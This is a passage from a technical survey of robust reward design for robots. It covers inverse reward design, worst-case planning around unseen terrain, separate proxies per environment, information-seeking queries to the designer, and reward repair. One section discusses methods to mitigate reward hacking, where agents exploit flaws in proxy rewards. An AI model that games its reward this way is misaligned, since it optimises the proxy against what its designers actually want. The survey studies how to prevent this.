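Suppose the target is worth 20, each step subtracts 1, and each training trip took six dry steps. A flood then cuts off the path. The robot can still reach the target in six steps, either by wading through three cells of water or by crossing two cells of ice. It has never seen water or ice, so a cell of either might be worth anything from −5 to +5. Relative to the training totals, the worst case is −15 for wading and −10 for the ice. Staying put scores −14, because the robot loses the target's 20 but avoids six steps. The robot therefore crosses the ice, which has the highest worst-case score.

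The robot prefers the ice because there is less of it than water and whoever wrote the prior gave both terrains the same range. It has no evidence that ice is safer. With a third cell of ice, that route would also score −15 and the robot would stay where it is. A completed dry trip is still a sensible standard, but when every plan departs from it, which departure looks smallest depends on the prior.

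### Novelty that the features miss

A robot can also match its baseline exactly and still be in danger. Suppose it measures terrain only by its red, green and blue values, and a patch of quicksand is the same colour as the dirt path. Six cells of quicksand then give the same feature totals as six cells of dirt, so the quicksand route scores zero under every candidate reward, the same as a trip the designer approved.

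A new colour doesn't necessarily make worst-case planning more cautious, as the earlier example of pure red lava showed. Once training has determined the values of three independent colours, such as green, yellow and white, all three weights are fixed, so the candidates agree about every other colour. Worst-case planning then adds no caution, whatever the new ground is made of.

The designer can fix this by adding a feature, such as a sensor for how firm the ground is, but only after someone notices that the feature is missing. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan say the robot should then revisit every proxy it has received, recompute the training totals with the extra feature included, and infer the posterior again with one more weight. If the ground was equally firm everywhere in training, the new weight stays uncertain and the robot becomes wary of soft ground.

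### Good surprises

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' pot of gold example shows a different failure, because here the robot does notice that the gold is new. Suppose the gold lies right beside the route, and the posterior gives it three equally likely values of −30, 0 and +30. Nothing in training distinguishes gold from lava, so the worst-case planner passes the gold by.

If the robot first asks the designer about the gold and takes it only when its value is +30, it gains 10 on average, minus the penalty for asking. But a robot that plans for the worst case has no reason to ask, because in that case the designer tells it to leave the gold alone and it gets only the penalty. So a cautious robot needs a separate rule for asking questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to dealing with wrong rewards, and several later projects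 have tried this.

### A separate reward for each environment

The designer could simply test the robot in more places, but it is hard to find one set of weights that works in all of them. A change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let her write a separate proxy for each environment instead. The robot works out the feature totals $\tilde\phi_i$ that each proxy produces in its own environment and adds up the evidence on a logarithmic scale:

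$$\log P(w \mid \text{all proxies and maps}) \;=\; \log P(w) + \sum_i \big(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi_i - \log \tilde Z_i(w)\big) + \text{constant}.$$

The proxies don't have to agree, since only the routes they produce count as evidence. If one map has dirt and grass and another has dirt and gravel, the designer only has to get one trade-off right for each map.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with people recruited online, who set the weights with sliders. Thirty participants worked on five grid maps, and 60 worked on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Each person designed rewards both ways. Across the two studies, separate design took an average of 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret (the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour) in new test environments. Separate design still led to less regret when the researchers applied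 the same Bayesian inference to the single reward, so the advantage didn't come only from treating the proxy as evidence.

In follow-up studies on varied sets of grid maps, the advantage shrank to 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. Separate design helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. When every map contained all five, the designer had to weigh them all at once under either method, and the two methods did about equally well. The time saving was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

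The studies show that separate proxies give a better estimate of the reward, but the participants had an easier job than a real designer because the researchers showed them the route they were supposed to produce. The robot also planned with the average reward of the posterior, so the studies don't test how a cautious planner would use the estimate.

### Choosing questions that narrow the posterior

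Mindermann and colleagues keep a single training environment and ask the designer more questions about it. In each query, she sees a small set of proxy rewards and picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in that environment. The robot updates its posterior as in inverse reward design and then chooses the next query. Since a query needn't include the best proxy, her answers can also show which of two poor outcomes she prefers.

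In their flight-shopping example, the designer's own proxy always picked the $7 nonstop flight, so the robot couldn't learn from it how she felt about overnight flights. The robot can ask her to choose between two proxies that both ignore stops, where one picks a $6 overnight flight and the other picks an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, and the robot learns that she would pay at least $2 more to avoid flying overnight.

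The robot chooses the query with the highest mutual information between her answer and the true reward $r^*$:

$$\mathrm{MI} = H[\text{answer}] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[H[\text{answer} \mid r^*]\big].$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high if the robot can't predict the answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the true reward, because it learns nothing from an answer that is random regardless of the reward.

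Suppose avoiding an overnight flight is worth either $3 or nothing to her, with equal odds, and the flights are otherwise alike. If both proxies in a query pick the same flight, she chooses at random. The robot's uncertainty about her answer is then at its maximum of 1 bit, but the second term is also 1 bit, so the query gives no information. In the query with the $6 and $8 flights, assuming β = 2, she picks the $8 flight 88% of the time if avoiding an overnight flight is worth $3 to her and 2% of the time if it is worth nothing. That query gives about 0.66 bits of information out of a possible 1.

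A pool of 100 proxies allows about 75 million possible five-proxy queries, too many to check. Mindermann and colleagues instead build each query one proxy at a time, always choosing the proxy that adds the most information. This takes about 500 evaluations, and it worked as well as searching 10,000 random queries. Even randomly chosen small queries led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. The researchers simulated all the answers with the same model of the designer that the robot used, so the tests don't show how well real people would answer.

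They acknowledge that no query can reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, such as lava.

### Letting the robot pick the environment

He and Dragan's method changes the environment instead of the proxies. The robot samples candidate environments from a simulator and estimates how much it would learn about the true reward from a new proxy for each one. It shows the designer the most informative environment, and she revises her proxy reward to work there.

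The approach was tested on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane among other cars and obstacles. The robot often proposed scenes that looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash. Choosing the most crowded scenes was less useful, probably because earlier revisions of the reward had already dealt with crowding.

Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards over four rounds. Their final rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, when the robot had chosen the scenes for those rounds than when the scenes were random or crowded. The method requires a lot of computation because the robot has to plan for every sampled reward in every candidate environment. With a thousand rewards and a hundred environments, that would mean 100,000 planning problems per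 round. The method can also propose only environments that the simulator can generate. He and Dragan warn that if deployment differs drastically from the development environments, the robot may still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

### Asking in batches after deployment

In Liampas's method, the deployed robot stores the environments it encounters until it has a batch, then selects a single query of five proxies that should be most informative across the batch. A person answers the query separately for each environment. The robot updates its posterior after each answer and carries the result over to the next batch.

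Until the robot knows the reward, it plans with one of the two cautious rules described earlier, neither of which uses the training outcome as a reference point. A cell whose features are all zero has a reward of zero under every candidate reward function, apart from a small penalty per step, so the robot's caution depends on where the features' zero point happens to be.

The number of queries depended on the size and number of batches.

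| Set-up | Queries until the robot found the true reward | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 batches of 5 environments, up to 5 queries each | 6 | 30 |
| 11 batches of 5 environments, 1 query each | 3 | 15 |
| 4 batches of 10 environments, up to 3 queries each | 1 | 10 |

With a single environment and the same way of choosing queries, the robot came close after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward. A program that knew the true reward gave all the answers.

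The test closest to the lava problem used six batches of five environments, with two queries per environment, and each batch introduced new features. The robot performed optimally after about 40 answers. While its uncertainty was still high, cautious planning roughly halved the variance of its rewards.

However, after 40 answers the robot has only reached the end of the fourth batch and hasn't met the features that arrive in the last two, so it can't have learned their weights from experience. The robot may be choosing from a finite list of candidate reward functions, as in Mindermann and colleagues' experiments. If the weights it has learned match only one function on the list, that function would also supply the weights for features the robot has never seen. A real designer's preferences don't come from such a list, so the result probably overstates how quickly a robot could learn about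 new terrain.

### What an answer does to the baseline

Each answer from the designer can add to the outcomes she has vouched for. In the flood example, suppose the robot asks her about a map where it can wade through three cells of water or take five extra steps over a bridge. If she chooses well and picks the proxy that sends it through the water, three cells of water can't be worse than five extra steps. The worst case for wading on the flooded map then rises from −15 to −5, which is better than the worst case for the ice or for staying put, so the robot wades.

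If she picks the bridge, the robot learns that water is worse than the bridge, and the worst case for wading stays at −15. The robot has learned nothing about ice and still crosses it. Her answer adds the bridge to the set of accepted outcomes, but the flooded map has no bridge.

The robot also has to choose which accepted outcome to use as its reference. Wading was acceptable because the bridge was far away. If the robot used that trip as its only reference, a dry route of the same length could score as low as −15, because water might be worth +5 per cell and the dry route has three fewer water cells. The robot would then wade even when a dry path was available. Keeping the original dry trip as the reference on maps with a dry path avoids this. None of these projects tested such a choice.

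### Human time, and knowing when to ask

Each of Liampas's ten to 30 answers requires a person to compare the behaviour of five proxies. If judging one route takes half a minute, ten answers take 25 minutes and 30 take 75. He tried to reduce the work by asking for one answer per batch, scored by total reward across its environments, but the posterior then did not converge on a reward function. This fits Ratner and colleagues' finding that people do better with one environment at a time.

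These methods choose which questions to ask, but they ask them on a schedule. Mindermann and colleagues ran 20 queries per experiment, and Liampas fixed the number of queries per batch in advance. Liampas's robot also encounters an environment before anyone answers questions about it, so it has to rely on cautious planning during that first encounter.

A robot could instead ask whenever its candidate reward functions score the available plans very differently. It would then ask about the water, the ice and the gold, but not about quicksand that looks like dirt. It can also fail to ask when its set of candidates is too simple. When Mindermann and colleagues' robot wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident and still had high regret. More answers had reduced its doubt without correcting the mistake, so it would have had little reason to ask again.

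### Repairing rewards, and letting language models write them

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from the designer's proxy and learn a correction $g$ to it:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \tilde r(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

The agent trains on the current reward, and people compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. The correction to the proxy reward stays near zero where the proxy already ranks the two behaviours as people do. Where the rankings differ, the method tends to lower the reward for the behaviour people rejected rather than raise the reward for the one they chose. The agent then trains again on the corrected reward.

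The reference policy therefore provides a contrast, and the agent doesn't have to stay near it. In the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato simulators, the trained agents did better than both the reference policy and agents trained on the uncorrected proxy with Laidlaw and colleagues' distance penalties. The method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random.

The researchers simulated the comparisons because collecting as many as they needed from experts would have cost too much. In insulin dosing, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse. The experiments also repair a reward for the environment where the agent already trains, so they don't show whether the correction would carry over to an environment with new features.

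Recent work on rewards written by language models has mostly focused on the training environment too. *RDA* (2026) defines reward design as finding the reward function whose trained policy best satisfies an instruction in a given environment. This is close to the designer's task in the lava example, and a high score in the training environment doesn't show how the policy would behave around lava. Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, measures uncertainty in the generated reward code and uses it to find parts worth reusing, which reduces the number of evaluations. The robot in the lava example is instead uncertain about what the designer wants in a place she never considered.

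A language model might still help with that doubt, because its training text includes information about lava and it could add a penalty that the designer forgot. If the training map had no lava, inverse reward design would ignore this penalty, just as it ignores a weight of −100 on deep water that never affected the robot's route. To use the language model's knowledge, the robot would have to put it into the prior.
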